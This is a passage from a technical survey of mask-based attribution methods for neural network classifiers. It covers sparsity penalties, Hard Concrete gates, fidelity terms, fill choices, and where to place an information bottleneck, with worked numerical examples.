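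Macdonald and colleagues estimate these quantities by passing the mean and variance of the fill through the network layer by layer, rather than by sampling. They treat the signal at each layer as if it were Gaussian. This replaces many noisy runs with one deterministic calculation, but introduces an approximation error that nobody has bounded. The simpler version of the method treats the units within a layer as uncorrelated, while a second version tracks the 30 strongest patterns of correlation.

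They tested the method on a small convolutional network with 99% accuracy on MNIST and on VGG-16, retrained to 93.5% accuracy on the colour photographs of STL-10. For each of 50 test images, they started with a random image, restored the original pixels in the order given by a relevance map, and measured how quickly the distortion fell. They averaged over 512 random fills per MNIST image and 64 per photograph, and ran the same test on seven other attribution methods.

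On MNIST, distortion fell fastest with the rate-distortion maps. For a handwritten six, the map marked an area at the top that separates a six from a zero or an eight. On STL-10, the maps again did best when only a few pixels had been restored, but other methods had lower distortion as more were restored. One likely reason is that a sparse mask gives most pixels a score of zero and the test breaks ties at random, so after the open pixels, the rest are restored in nearly random order.

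The win at low rates is also less impressive than it looks, because the test measures nearly the same quantity that the method minimises, an advantage the other methods lacked. The result does show that the relaxation and the Gaussian shortcut work well enough to find small sets that preserve the score, which the hardness theorems had left in doubt.

The L1 penalty is the same for a mask of 0.3 everywhere as for a mask that opens 30% of the units and shuts the rest. Formby and colleagues reject it for their jointly trained masks because a network can satisfy it by dimming the whole image. They instead fit a beta distribution, from a flexible family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1, to the values of each mask and penalise its KL divergence from a target distribution concentrated near 0 and 1. The target has a mean of 0.29 and is the same for every image. This pushes the masks for a bird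 that fills the frame and a bird in the distance towards the same share of open pixels, so a mask's area is a poor measure of how much of the image the classifier needed.

*EXP-CAM* (2025) keeps a penalty on the open area and adds a second one, the sum of m − m² over all pixels, where m is a pixel's mask value. This second penalty is zero when m is 0 or 1 and largest at 0.5, so it pushes values below 0.5 down and values above 0.5 up. That sharpens the map, but a pixel on the wrong side of 0.5 early in the fit may get stuck there.

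If a unit has no effect on the prediction, the fidelity term does not push its gate either way, so even a weak penalty decides the gate's value. *Causal Head Gating* (2025) uses this to sort the attention heads of language models, the components that move information between words. It first fits the gates without a penalty, then continues twice from the fitted values, once with a small term that pushes gates open and once with the sign reversed to push them shut. Heads that help the task stay open both times, heads that interfere stay shut both times, and irrelevant heads open or shut depending on the penalty. The comparison can mistake a redundant head for an irrelevant one. If either of two heads is enough, the closing penalty may shut one of them while the opening penalty leaves both open.

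### A budget instead of a weight

The weight β is hard to choose because the right value depends on the scale of the classifier's scores. Macdonald and colleagues used 0.5 on MNIST and 0.05 on STL-10, each tuned on a single image. Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions*, had this problem with a classifier of musical instruments. They fitted one gate to the loudness of all frequencies and another to their phase, with the same β for every instrument. For mallet instruments, the penalty outweighed the loss in score, and both gates ended mostly shut, open with probability 0.005 and 0.217. They conclude that β may need adjusting for each input.

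In the method of Macdonald, Besançon and Pokutta, the analyst instead fixes a budget k, and the Frank-Wolfe algorithm from 1956 is used to minimise the distortion among masks whose values sum to at most k. At each step, the algorithm uses the gradient to estimate which k units would reduce the distortion most if opened, and forms a target mask that opens these fully and shuts all others. It then moves the current mask a fraction of the way towards the target, and this fraction shrinks over successive steps. The new mask stays within the budget because it is a weighted average of two masks that are within it.

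Using the same networks and restoration test, they found that a mask fitted for one k had low distortion when about k pixels were restored but did worse at other sizes. Averaging masks fitted for several budgets ordered the pixels better. On STL-10 they averaged 15 masks, with budgets from 2,000 to 50,000 of the 150,528 input values, and the average beat the original penalised version at every size. Larger budgets also kept the areas already open and added to them. On a photograph of a monkey, small budgets opened parts of the face and body, and larger ones added more of the body and the tail.

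The budgets also show how sparse each value of β had made the mask. On MNIST, the original penalised mask most resembled the one for k = 100, or 13% of the pixels. On STL-10, its sparsity was closest to k = 2,000, or 1.3% of the values. A reader comparing the two maps could have mistaken this tenfold difference for a difference between the classifiers.

A fixed budget puts no penalty on opening units within it, so the method uses the whole budget if doing so lowers the distortion at all. An easy picture then gets as large a map as a hard one, and the map's size no longer measures how much of the picture the classifier needed. The budget also limits the sum of the mask values, not the number of open units, so k = 100 may mean 100 fully open pixels or 200 half-open ones.

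Kolek and colleagues describe a method that does keep to a set number of open units. It starts with every unit shut and opens one at a time, always choosing the one that lowers the distortion most. For 100 open pixels on an MNIST digit, this means evaluating the distortion about 73,000 times, so the method suits small problems. It can also fail when units matter only together. Suppose a classifier outputs "stop sign" only when the input shows both red and eight sides, and "other" when either is missing. Opening just one of these cues doesn't lower the distortion, so the search ranks it no higher than an irrelevant unit.

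### Gates that shut completely: the Hard Concrete distribution

Gradient descent can't directly minimize the L0 norm, which counts the open gates, because the count stays the same as a gate moves from 0.9 to 0.2, then drops suddenly at 0. Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L₀ Regularization*, solved this by making the gates random. The penalty becomes the expected number of open gates, which changes smoothly as the analyst adjusts the probabilities. They developed the method to prune network weights during training, but it also works for masks.

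Ordinary on-off coin flips would still block the gradient of the fidelity term. The Hard Concrete distribution replaces them with a random number that varies smoothly but often lands exactly on 0 or 1. Each gate has one adjustable number θ, and drawing its value takes three steps.

1. Draw u uniformly between 0 and 1, and compute s = sigmoid((ln u − ln(1−u) + θ)/τ), where sigmoid(a) = 1/(1+e^−a). The fixed temperature τ controls how strongly s crowds towards the ends of the interval.
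2. Stretch s from the interval (0, 1) to a slightly wider one, usually from −0.1 to 1.1.
3. Clip the result, so that everything below 0 becomes 0 and everything above 1 becomes 1.

With θ = 0 and τ = 0.5, for example, u = 0.7 gives s ≈ 0.84, which stretches to 0.91 and stays there. A draw of u = 0.9 gives s ≈ 0.99, stretches to 1.09 and is cut to 1, while u = 0.1 ends at exactly 0. If the stretched interval runs from g to h, the probability that a gate is open at all is

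P(m ≠ 0) = sigmoid(θ − τ · ln(−g/h))

The penalty is β times the sum of these probabilities. It can be computed without sampling, and its gradient with respect to θ is exact. The fidelity term still requires random draws. Draws that land on the flat, clipped parts contribute no gradient, but over many draws, enough land between those parts for the fit to proceed.

The choice of τ and the interval strongly affects how often a gate is exactly 0 or 1. At θ = 0 and τ = 0.5, the usual interval puts 46% of the draws at exactly 0 or 1. *BFHD* (2026), which uses these gates to decide which measurements in a clinical assessment are recoverable, sets τ to 1/8 and stretches the interval from −1 to 2. By the same formula, this raises the share to about 96%. The gates then behave almost like real switches, but the fidelity term gets a gradient from only about one draw in 25.

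After the fit, the analyst has to turn random gates into a fixed map. Louizos and colleagues drop the noise, stretch sigmoid(θ) and clip it. With the usual interval, this shuts every gate whose θ is below about −2.4. At τ = 0.5, a gate at that limit was still open in 23% of the draws during the fit, so the final mask may remove a unit that the fitted prediction sometimes relied on. Running the classifier once more with the final mask is a worthwhile check that it still gives the same answer.

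The gates make the count trainable, but the smallest set is still hard to find. De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020), in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, compared Hard Concrete masks with an exhaustive search on a small classifier of film-review sentences. The masks matched an optimal set for 33% of the sentences, against 9% for an older method of training on-off gates. About 81% of the words they kept were also in the exact solution. So even on sentences short enough for exact search, the relaxation usually finds a set that is close to the smallest one but not the same.

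### Three units under three penalties

This example, with invented numbers, shows how the penalties differ. The classifier's score is a weighted sum of three units, each at its average activation, and the fill is independent noise around that average. The expected distortion is then a sum with one term per unit, ½a²(1−m)², where a² is the variance that the unit adds to the score when noise replaces it. The value of a² is 4 for the strong unit, 1 for the medium one and 0.25 for the weak one, and β is 0.4.

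Under L1, each unit adds βm to the objective. Setting the derivative to zero gives m = 1 − β/a², or 0 if that is negative. Under L0, an open unit adds β whatever its mask value, so the best mask value for an open unit is 1. Opening the unit reduces distortion by ½a², which lowers the objective if ½a² is greater than β. The information penalty for a unit at its average is −ln(1−m) + ½(1−m)² − ½ nats, and the best mask value is m = 1 − √(β/(a²+β)).

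| Penalty | Strong unit | Medium unit | Weak unit | Remaining distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1, β = 0.4 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.23 |
| L1 budget, k = 2 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| L0, β = 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Information cost, β = 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.22 | 0.40 |

The L1 penalty removes the weak unit, but it also shrinks the mask values of the two units it keeps. The medium unit's mask value of 0.6 doesn't mean that the classifier uses 60% of that unit, since the value depends on β and would be 0.8 with β = 0.2. A budget of 1.5 would give the same masks as β = 0.4. A budget of 2 partly opens all three units instead of selecting the two most important ones.

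The L0 penalty selects units and leaves the ones it keeps unchanged, so the second stage receives their ordinary activations instead of a mixture with noise. But the map doesn't show which of the two open units matters more, and it can change abruptly with a small change in β. The medium unit is fully open at β = 0.49 and removed at β = 0.51.

The information penalty, used alone, gives no exact zeros for units with any effect. Opening a gate slightly lowers the distortion in proportion to m, while the information penalty starts out proportional to m², so a slightly open gate always gives a lower total loss than a closed one. This also holds for activations away from the average. Even a unit with a² = 0.01, which contributes almost nothing, would get a mask value of 0.012. An L1 penalty grows as βm, so gates with a² below β stay shut. On an information map, the analyst has to choose the score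 below which a region counts as closed, and can confirm the choice only by closing the region and running the classifier again.

A β of 0.4 isn't equally strict in each row, since one penalty is measured in nats and the others in open units. Changing β wouldn't remove the differences in shape, because at any β the information penalty can't produce an exact zero, and L1 can't leave the strong unit at exactly 1 while removing the weak one.

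### Smoothness

A count or sum of open units doesn't depend on where they are, so a hundred pixels scattered over a photograph add as much as a hundred in one patch. According to *EXP-CAM*, a penalty on area alone often leaves isolated speckles that are hard to interpret. Kolek and colleagues got similarly jittery maps on ImageNet photographs with an L1 penalty, even after 2,000 steps with 64 random fills each. That is 128,000 runs of the classifier for one map, compared with 100 for IBA.

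The common remedy is total variation, the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring mask values. An isolated open pixel differs from its four neighbours and adds 4, so a hundred scattered pixels add 400. A solid ten-by-ten square differs from its surroundings only along its edge, so it adds 40. This penalty therefore favours compact regions over scattered ones when both preserve the prediction about equally well.

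The penalty's formula also affects how sharp the edges are. If the penalty adds up absolute differences between neighbouring pixels, a step from 0 to 1 adds 1 whether it happens at once or over ten pixels, so sharp edges can survive. Formby and colleagues square the differences, so the sudden step still adds 1 but the gradual one adds only 0.1, which favours soft edges. They describe the penalty as preserving sharp boundaries, which fits the absolute version better.

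Smoothness makes maps easier to read, but it weakens the link between an open pixel and its effect on the classifier. Suppose the classifier ignores a pixel inside an open region. Closing it lowers the sparsity penalty by β but creates a hole that adds 4 to the total variation. If the weight on smoothness is more than a quarter of β, the pixel stays open. A relevant pixel far from the others may close because the penalty for keeping it open alone is too large. A smooth patch may therefore contain pixels that only the smoothness term keeps open. The alternative is to choose different units. Kolek and colleagues also apply the mask to wavelet coefficients, which describe an image as a sum of patterns at several scales, so a sparse mask already gives a fairly smooth picture.

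*SSplain* (Sunger, Imbiriba and colleagues, 2025) combines a limit on the number of open pixels with total variation. The classifier it explains grades retinopathy of prematurity, an eye disease of premature babies, from retinal images processed to show only the blood vessels. Doctors judge the disease by how wide and twisted the vessels are. Scattered pixels would be of little use here because a twist is visible only along a stretch of vessel.

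SSplain looks for the mask that minimises the classification loss plus a small weight times the mask's total variation. Mask values must lie between 0 and 1, only vessel pixels can be open, and at most half of them can be. Gradient descent can't handle the limit on the number of open pixels, so the method uses an algorithm called ADMM, which splits the problem among three copies of the mask.

1. The first copy takes gradient steps to lower the loss and the total variation, while a further term pulls it towards the other two.
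2. The second copy keeps the largest values up to the limit and sets the rest to zero. The third cuts all values to the range from 0 to 1.
3. A running record of the remaining disagreement strengthens the pull in the next round.

After 50 rounds the copies should roughly agree, but this isn't guaranteed for a problem that involves a count. The algorithm returns the first copy, so the limit holds exactly only if the copies have converged. Sunger and colleagues also ran a version that limits the sum of the mask values, with the limit set to make the two versions comparably sparse. The version with the count did as well or better in every analysis on the retina images.

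Both versions beat nine other explanation methods on 100 test images. The classifier's accuracy recovered sooner when pixels were added from highest-ranked to lowest, and fell more when they were removed in that order. The selected pixels also formed longer connected stretches of vessel. The maps tended to highlight wide and twisted vessels, although the objective doesn't measure width or twisting. This last result is the most interesting because the smoothness penalty can explain the long stretches but not why twisted vessels were highlighted more.

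The comparison is not quite even, though, because SSplain can open only vessel pixels, while most of the other methods could also rank pixels in the black background, where there is nothing to restore. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, SSplain still did best when pixels were added, but two of the other methods did better when pixels were removed. Sunger and colleagues also note that the maps depend on the quality of the earlier processing. If that processing misses a vessel, the vessel will be absent from both the classifier's input and the map.

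## What must survive the masking, and what fills the gaps

A penalty alone would shut every gate. Some stay open because the method also compares a target with the classifier's output after masking. The analyst must choose this comparison, called the fidelity term, and the fill, which replaces what the mask removes. Changing either can move the relevance from one object in a photograph to another, even if the classifier and the penalty stay the same.

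### Three ways to compare outputs

Take a photograph of a dog and a cat, to which an animal classifier gives the probabilities 0.60 for "dog", 0.35 for "cat" and 0.05 for "fox". The analyst wants to explain "dog" and has three candidate masks. One leaves both animals visible, one hides the cat, and one hides just enough of the cat to make it look like a fox. With invented outputs, the three common fidelity terms rate these masks as follows (lower is better):

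| Mask | Dog, cat, fox | Cross-entropy for "dog" | Squared change in "dog" | Divergence from the full output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both animals visible | 0.60, 0.35, 0.05 | 0.51 | 0 | 0 |
| Cat hidden | 0.95, 0.03, 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.63 |
| Cat made fox-like | 0.60, 0.05, 0.35 | 0.51 | 0 | 0.58 |

Cross-entropy, −ln p(dog), doesn't include the original output, so it is lowest when the probability of "dog" is 1, however unsure the classifier was about the intact photograph. This is how the masks of Schulz and colleagues could make ResNet-50 more accurate than it is without them. A final probability near 1 shows only that enough positive evidence was left. The fit may also have removed some positive evidence, though Schulz and colleagues take the high final probabilities as a sign that it removed only negative evidence.

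The squared change, which Macdonald and colleagues used, penalises a rise in the probability as much as a fall. But it doesn't measure changes in the other classes, so it can't distinguish the intact cat from the fox-like one. The KL divergence from the full output registers a change in any class. Switching to it only requires replacing the single class in the cross-entropy target with the classifier's own list of probabilities, because the loss then equals the divergence plus a constant that doesn't depend on the mask.

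For the squared change, the analyst must also choose between probabilities and the raw scores from which the classifier computes them. Kolek and colleagues point out that adding the same number to every raw score leaves the probabilities unchanged. A shift of 3 in all scores would therefore produce a squared change of 9 in each raw score, although the prediction is the same. With probabilities, a mask can discard much of the evidence while barely increasing the squared change. In a two-class problem, for example, cutting the winner's lead in raw score from 10 to 6 lowers its probability only from 0.99995 to 0.9975. Kolek and colleagues used probabilities for photographs and raw scores for musical instruments.

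### How a map can overstate its class

Class-dependent methods compute a separate map for each class. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) prove in *Don't be fooled* that such a map can make its class look more likely than it is. Their proof uses only two features, A and B, which are on 80% and 50% of the time, independently. There are three classes. The first has probability 1 if A is on and B is off, and 0.5 otherwise, and the other two split the rest equally. The classifier therefore always predicts the first class.

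An explanation may show one feature. The method in the proof shows A whenever A is on, and B otherwise. A reader who sees one feature and averages over the other gets these probabilities for the first class:

| A | B | True probability | Feature shown | Probability given that feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 0.5 | A | 0.75 |
| on | off | 1.0 | A | 0.75 |
| off | on | 0.5 | B | 0.5 |
| off | off | 0.5 | B | 0.9 |

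In the first and last rows, which together cover half of all inputs, the method leaves out the feature that counts against the prediction. A reader who knew the selection rule could infer the missing feature in the last row, because the method shows B only when A is off. Knowing the rule doesn't help in the first row.

If the method uses the true label instead of the prediction, part of the input can seem to predict the label better than the whole input does. In another of their examples, the label is 1 with a probability equal to the average of two numbers, one drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and the other fixed at 0.5. If the first number is 0.2, the probability of a 1 is 0.35. When the label is 1, the method hides the first number, and the probability of a 1 rises to 0.5. When the label is 0, the method shows that number, and the probability of a 0 stays at 0.65. The correct label always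 looks at least as likely as it does given both numbers, and sometimes more likely.

A map computed from the input alone can't produce this gain on average, because the masked input is then a processed version of the input, and processing can't add information about the label. This also applies to a map for the predicted class, since that class is computed from the input. But the limit holds only for the average over all inputs, and individual predictions can still look too certain, as in the table. Jethani and colleagues describe a hypothetical hospital patient with a 55% chance of readmission. If the explanation leaves out "denies" from a note that the patient denies chest pain, the chance might appear to be 80%.

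Jethani and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice, using seven class-dependent methods, none of them a bottleneck, on heart recordings, retinal photographs and hospital discharge summaries. When the class was the true label, many of the methods picked out features that predicted the label better than the full input did, on all three datasets. Two versions of SHAP can be compared more cleanly because they differ only in the fidelity term. SHAP-S values a set of features by the probability of the predicted class, and SHAP-KL by the divergence from the full output. The researchers restored features in order of relevance and averaged the log-probability of the correct label, so values closer to zero are better. SHAP-KL scored −0.073 and SHAP-S −0.095 on the heart recordings, and −1.01 and −1.46 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Their scores were too close to tell them apart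 on the retinal images (−1.60 and −1.62) and the discharge summaries (−0.618 and −0.614). These results support the divergence only modestly, because Jethani and colleagues also prove that a map that minimises the divergence is the best possible on this measure.

Class-dependent maps are still useful when the analyst is interested in the same class for every input. If a model predicts which molecules stop a bacterium from growing, a chemist may want to know which parts of a molecule raise the predicted probability, and care less about what lowers it. But the map shouldn't then be used to summarize why the model gave a particular molecule a probability of 55%.

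### Captions instead of classes

CLIP has no fixed list of classes. One network turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding, a second network does the same for a text, and training makes the embeddings of matching pairs point in similar directions. The match score is the cosine of the angle between them. In M2IB, the method from *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution*, the masked image signal has to predict the caption's embedding. To make this computable, M2IB treats the caption's embedding e as a draw from a Gaussian with variance 1 centred on the masked image's embedding g. The log-probability is then −½‖e − g‖² plus a constant. Since both embeddings have length 1, ‖e − g‖² is 2 − 2·cos(e, g), so the fidelity term reduces to the cosine plus a constant. The text has a separate mask, and the masked text has to predict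 the image's embedding in the same way.

The fit maximizes the cosine rather than preserving its original value, so it can delete counter-evidence, just as it can with cross-entropy. In a test on 2,000 captioned web images, 41.6% matched their captions better when only the parts the map rated highly were kept. The paper counts this as a success, because removing noise should raise the match. By the standard of Jethani and colleagues, the map makes the match look too good. Both readings are reasonable, because the map may be a good guide to where the caption's subject is but a poor guide to how well the caption fits the image.

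M2IB also changes the fill, using noise with a mean of zero and a spread that the analyst tunes, whereas IBA measures the mean and variance of each unit. The information cost formula compares the passed signal with noise of spread 1. With any other spread, a unit whose signal is fully blocked no longer scores zero. At a spread of 2, for example, it would score 0.81 nats.

On chest X-rays with boxes drawn around the findings, M2IB's maps overlapped the boxes by 22.6%, measured as the shared area divided by the combined area. The best of five other methods reached 21.7%. The M2IB paper notes that a box is a crude target for an irregular region, and that the version of CLIP used had not been trained to locate findings. The maps also sometimes marked only part of an object, such as a bridge, and the paper suggests that CLIP relies on just a few patterns. But a smaller β enlarged the marked area,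 so the penalty may have removed parts that CLIP does use.

The Narrowing Information Bottleneck, the scaling method of Zhu and colleagues, keeps the cosine but doesn't search for a mask that maximises it, so it doesn't reward hiding evidence against the caption. On the web images, the match dropped by 0.94 when only the highly rated parts were left, against 1.12 for M2IB at its usual β of 0.1. But the paper's appendix shows that M2IB with β = 0.01 does better than the new method on images from all three datasets (0.87, 0.84 and 1.25, against 0.94, 0.90 and 1.45), so the advantage on images comes from the setting of β. On text the new method does clearly better, with a drop of 0.27 on the web captions against 0.93 for M2IB at its best β.

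The drop for text grew from 0.21 with 5 steps to 0.47 with 20. This is odd because the method approximates an integral by adding up small steps, so more steps should bring it closer to its own definition. The number of steps has partly replaced β as a setting that needs tuning.

### Captions that don't fit

Both methods assume that the caption belongs to the image. Huang and colleagues cite a study of a large video collection in which more than half of the clips did not match their captions. An ordinary bottleneck still produces a map for such pairs, because even an unrelated caption has an embedding. Some units will move the image's embedding slightly towards the caption's, and fitting the bottleneck opens those units.

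In the Tempered Information Bottleneck (TIB) of Huang and colleagues, a small network predicts a variance σ² for each pair, and the loss becomes

(d/2) · ln σ² + (misfit)/(2σ²) + β · (information cost)

where d is the length of the embedding and the misfit is the squared distance between prediction and target. A large σ² weakens the fidelity term, while the logarithm stops σ² from growing without limit. For a given misfit, the loss is lowest at σ² = misfit/d. If the misfit doubles, σ² doubles too, the pull of the fidelity term is halved, and the penalty can shut more gates. In practice, a further factor of σ²ᵅ, with α between 0 and 1, keeps the training stable by undoing part of this weighting. At α = 1 it would undo all of it.

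To test the method, Huang and colleagues corrupted the captions of images in which the described object had a known outline. They either deleted one to three details or replaced one detail with another of the same kind. The maps overlapped the object as follows:

| Caption | M2IB | TIB |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.2% | 16.3% |
| Details deleted | 11.8% | 14.2% |
| Detail replaced | 8.7% | 11.8% |

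TIB did best in every row, including against seven other methods, and its score fell less when the captions were wrong. But the test can't show whether TIB produces a weaker map for a bad caption, which is its purpose, because the test rescales every map to run from 0 to 1 before measuring the overlap. A faint map therefore counts as much as a strong one. For captions unrelated to the image, the only evidence is example pictures.

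It is also unclear whether the gain comes from handling mismatches. One measure was the share of pairs whose match improved when only the highly rated parts were left. Replacing the learned σ² with a fixed value lowered this share by 4.2 points for correct captions, 3.8 for captions with deletions and 4.1 for those with replacements. If the weighting worked mainly by discounting bad captions, the loss should have been smallest for the correct ones. Another experiment supports the paper's account better. When correct captions were rewritten in vaguer language, their predicted variance fell as the fit continued, while the variance for corrupted captions stayed high. The variance therefore seems to separate wrong captions from difficult but correct ones.

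### A black cat and a black fill

The fill matters as much as the comparison. In a photograph of a black cat in snow, the cat has brightness 0 and the snow has brightness 1. The classifier's score for "cat" is the brightness of the surroundings minus the brightness of the centre, which is 1 here. Let the fidelity term be the squared change in the score, and let each open region add 0.1. The total loss for each mask then depends on the fill:

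| Fill | Nothing open | Cat open | Snow open | Both open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 1.00 | 1.10 | **0.10** | 0.20 |
| White (1) | 1.00 | **0.10** | 1.10 | 0.20 |
| Grey (0.5) | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.35 | **0.20** |
| Random brightness | 1.17 | 0.43 | 0.43 | **0.20** |

The classifier uses both regions. With a black fill, the best mask nevertheless opens only the snow, because painting a black cat black changes nothing. A white fill hides the relevance of the snow in the same way. Only the last two fills produce a map of both regions. (In the last row, each region gets its own brightness, drawn evenly between 0 and 1.)

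The same thing happens with any constant fill when a unit already has the fill's value. A fill of zeros inside a network hides the relevance of units that matter because they are zero, and a fill with each unit's average hides the relevance of units that happen to be at their average. Matched noise avoids this, since a random value rarely equals the original. A blurred copy of the image removes edges and texture but keeps broad areas of colour. If the classifier recognises a beach by its blue and yellow areas, it may give the same answer with every gate shut, and the map will be empty.

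A learned vector is a fill whose values the analyst fits by gradient descent. If the analyst fits a separate vector for each input, the vector can supply evidence for the class, and the mask can then shut every gate. Using one vector for the whole dataset limits this, although that vector may still favour a common class. The analyst can check any fill by running the classifier with every gate shut. If the classifier already gives the answer being explained, the fill supplies some of the evidence.

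The black cat can also disappear from the displayed map. Kolek and colleagues display their wavelet maps by multiplying the mask by the image, and they warn that a black region of the image stays black even if it was relevant.

Their musical instrument classifier gives a real example of relevant silence. When they filled the masked frequencies with plausible sound from a generator, many frequencies turned out to be relevant even though the recording had almost no sound there. They conclude that the classifier relies on whether those frequencies are missing. Filling with silence would have left these frequencies almost unchanged, so the map could not have marked them as relevant.

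### Inputs the classifier has never seen

Most fills produce inputs unlike anything in the training data, such as a photograph with a cat-shaped hole full of random static. Training barely constrains the classifier's output for such an input, so the comparison may measure its reaction to the static instead of the loss of the cat. This off-distribution problem can distort a map in two ways. The fill may introduce strange edges that make the prediction fail, so the region behind it looks necessary even if the classifier had ignored its content. Or the fit may find an arrangement of open regions and fill that happens to produce the right answer, although neither the photograph nor the fill contains much evidence for it. Jethani and colleagues add that unrealistic fills make explanation methods easier to attack, because someone who wants to hide a classifier's bias can build the classifier to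 behave differently on masked inputs.

Matched noise reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. IBA matches the mean and variance of each unit separately, but neighbouring units in real activations tend to rise and fall together. Many layers also output only zero or positive numbers. For a unit with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, Gaussian noise is negative 31% of the time, and the next layer has never received a negative value from that unit. The scaling method of Zhu and colleagues adds no noise, but it amounts to filling the gaps with zeros. At a tenth of full strength, every activation in the layer is far smaller than in normal use.

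### What realistic fills cost

The most direct remedy is a generator that completes the input plausibly. Kolek and colleagues compare four kinds of fill (constants, noise, blur and generated content) and class only generated content as in-distribution. For the instrument classifier, they had to train a network with 737,266 parameters to complete the masked sounds, stopping when the results looked satisfactory. Fitting a mask then took a million steps, compared with 2,000 for their photographs with a noise fill. The generator is not the only reason for the difference, because the step size for sound was also 300 times smaller.

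A simpler model can sometimes fill the gaps. Kolek and colleagues also studied a network that estimates radio signal strength across a city from a map of the buildings and a few measurements. They replaced deleted measurements with estimates from a second network that was given only the buildings and the transmitters. The replacements were plausible and contained no information from the measurements.

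Generated fills also change the meaning of the map. Suppose a classifier looks only at a cat's head, and the mask leaves only the tail visible. A good generator completes the picture with a suitable head, and the classifier still answers "cat". The map therefore marks the tail, which the classifier never used, because the tail is enough to work out what the classifier needs. A less realistic fill that ignores the visible regions, such as random noise, would give a more faithful map here, because the tail alone would not preserve the answer.

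Jethani and colleagues instead train a substitute for the classifier on inputs with randomly chosen parts removed, so that masked inputs resemble its training data. Training on a single graphics processor took 17 minutes for the heart recordings and 22 hours for the retinal photographs. The substitute was about as accurate as the original on complete inputs, but the map describes the substitute, and two classifiers with the same accuracy can rely on different cues.

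## Where the bottleneck is placed

The same classifier and photograph can give different maps when the gate is placed at different layers. Deep in an image network, the gate acts on a small grid of units, so the analyst has to enlarge a coarse map to fit the picture. Near the pixels, the map is fine enough, but the formula overestimates the information passing through the gate by much more, and the fit may delete regions that the classifier needs. One remedy is to fit the mask deep in the network and carry the result back to the pixels. Another is to gate many layers at once.

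### Coarse maps and inflated costs

Schulz and colleagues recommend placing the bottleneck at a layer that "still contains local information". In ResNet-50 they placed it after the third of five layer groups, where each position in the 28 × 28 grid covers 8 × 8 pixels. The last group has a 7 × 7 grid, so each position covers 32 × 32 pixels, enough for a dog's whole snout. Interpolating between them makes the picture smoother but adds no detail.

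In early layers, the main problem is again that the formula counts overlapping units separately, and the excess grows as more units overlap. Suppose 16 neighbouring units always have the same Gaussian activation, which might be nearly true over a patch of clear sky. If each gate has m = 0.9, the formula gives 51 bits, while the true information is about 5.2 bits.

*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* shows the effect on a photograph of a broom. With the gate at conv4_1, the eighth convolutional layer of VGG-16, the IBA map marks the broom. As the gate moves towards conv1_1, the first layer, the broom fades and the information spreads evenly over the picture. The paper attributes this to the inflated penalty, which leads the fit to replace more of the signal with noise, including signal that the prediction depends on. A β tuned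 at one layer may also be too strict at another, which would produce similar maps, so a single photograph can't separate the two causes.

No formula gives the best compromise. *Extending Information Bottleneck Attribution to Video Sequences* (2025) compared maps by eye for two deepfake detectors and chose block 4 of Xception and layer 9 of VGG11, because deeper layers gave maps too diffuse to show small traces of manipulation. Choosing by eye is practical, but it favours layers whose maps match the analyst's expectations, whether or not the detector relies on those traces.

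### InputIBA: from a deep mask back to the pixels

InputIBA, the method the broom photograph was meant to motivate, fits a mask at a layer where the Gaussian assumption is reasonable and then searches for a pixel mask with the same effect. It does this in three steps.

1. Fit an ordinary IBA mask at a deep layer (conv4_1 in VGG-16). This fixes a target: activations that keep their signal where the gates are open and consist of noise where they are shut.
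2. Search for a pixel mask g, and for the mean and spread of the noise that fills its gaps, such that the first stage turns the masked image into activations distributed like the target.
3. Fit the final pixel mask m with the usual cross-entropy and information cost, using g as a prior, meaning an initial assumption about which pixels should pass.

The second step has to compare two distributions that can't be written as formulas, so InputIBA uses adversarial training, which trains two sets of adjustable numbers against each other. A small network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish 200 samples of the target from the activations produced by masked images. The generator, which consists of g and the noise settings, adjusts g to make them harder to distinguish. An exact match may not exist, because neighbouring deep units take input from overlapping patches, and a pixel mask can't pass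 everything to one unit while blocking everything from the next.

In the third step, the cost of a pixel in nats is

ln[(1−g·m)/(1−m)] + [(1−m)² + (1−g)²m²t²] / [2(1−g·m)²] − ½

where t is again the number of standard deviations from the average. With g = 0 this is IBA's formula. With g = 1 it is zero for every m. For a pixel at its average brightness and m = 0.9, the cost is 2.6 bits if g = 0 but only 0.4 bits if g = 0.9. The final fit can therefore keep the pixels that step 2 opened at little cost, and the broom survives.

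In IBA, the average number of bits is an upper bound on the information that passes, because the reference distribution is the same for every image. Here the reference depends on g and on the photograph's own pixel values, so a pixel can pass almost unchanged without adding any bits, and the count no longer gives that bound. The paper's map is the final mask, not a count of bits. A value of zero still means that the network receives only noise from that pixel. If the prediction holds, IBA's guarantee now applies to pixels instead of deep units.

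The InputIBA paper reports a test on 2,000 ImageNet photographs in which pixels were deleted from the highest score down and the network's output was averaged over the deletions. The average was 0.045 for InputIBA and 0.090 for IBA, where lower is better. Inserting pixels in the same order gave nearly equal results, 0.710 and 0.713. The gain on deletion alone deserves some caution because, as Schulz and colleagues note about such tests, small scattered changes can disrupt a network without removing anything it needs. One map took 24 seconds on a single graphics processor.

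The same steps work for recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and update a hidden state as they go. IBA gives each word the score of the hidden state at the same position. But the state at the twentieth word also depends on the first nineteen, so its score may reflect those earlier words rather than the twentieth. InputIBA doesn't copy scores from hidden states to words. Its second step looks for an input mask that produces the target activations, so the input and the hidden layer don't need the same layout.

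The paper tried this on a four-layer LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, trained to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. In the printed example, IBA gave high scores to all the words, while InputIBA gave them to only some. IBA may have failed partly because of how the gates were fitted. The learning rate for the hidden gate was 0.00005, compared with 1 for images. If the gates started at α = 5 as usual, Adam would need about 100,000 steps to bring one to half open.

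### Scoring words in a transformer

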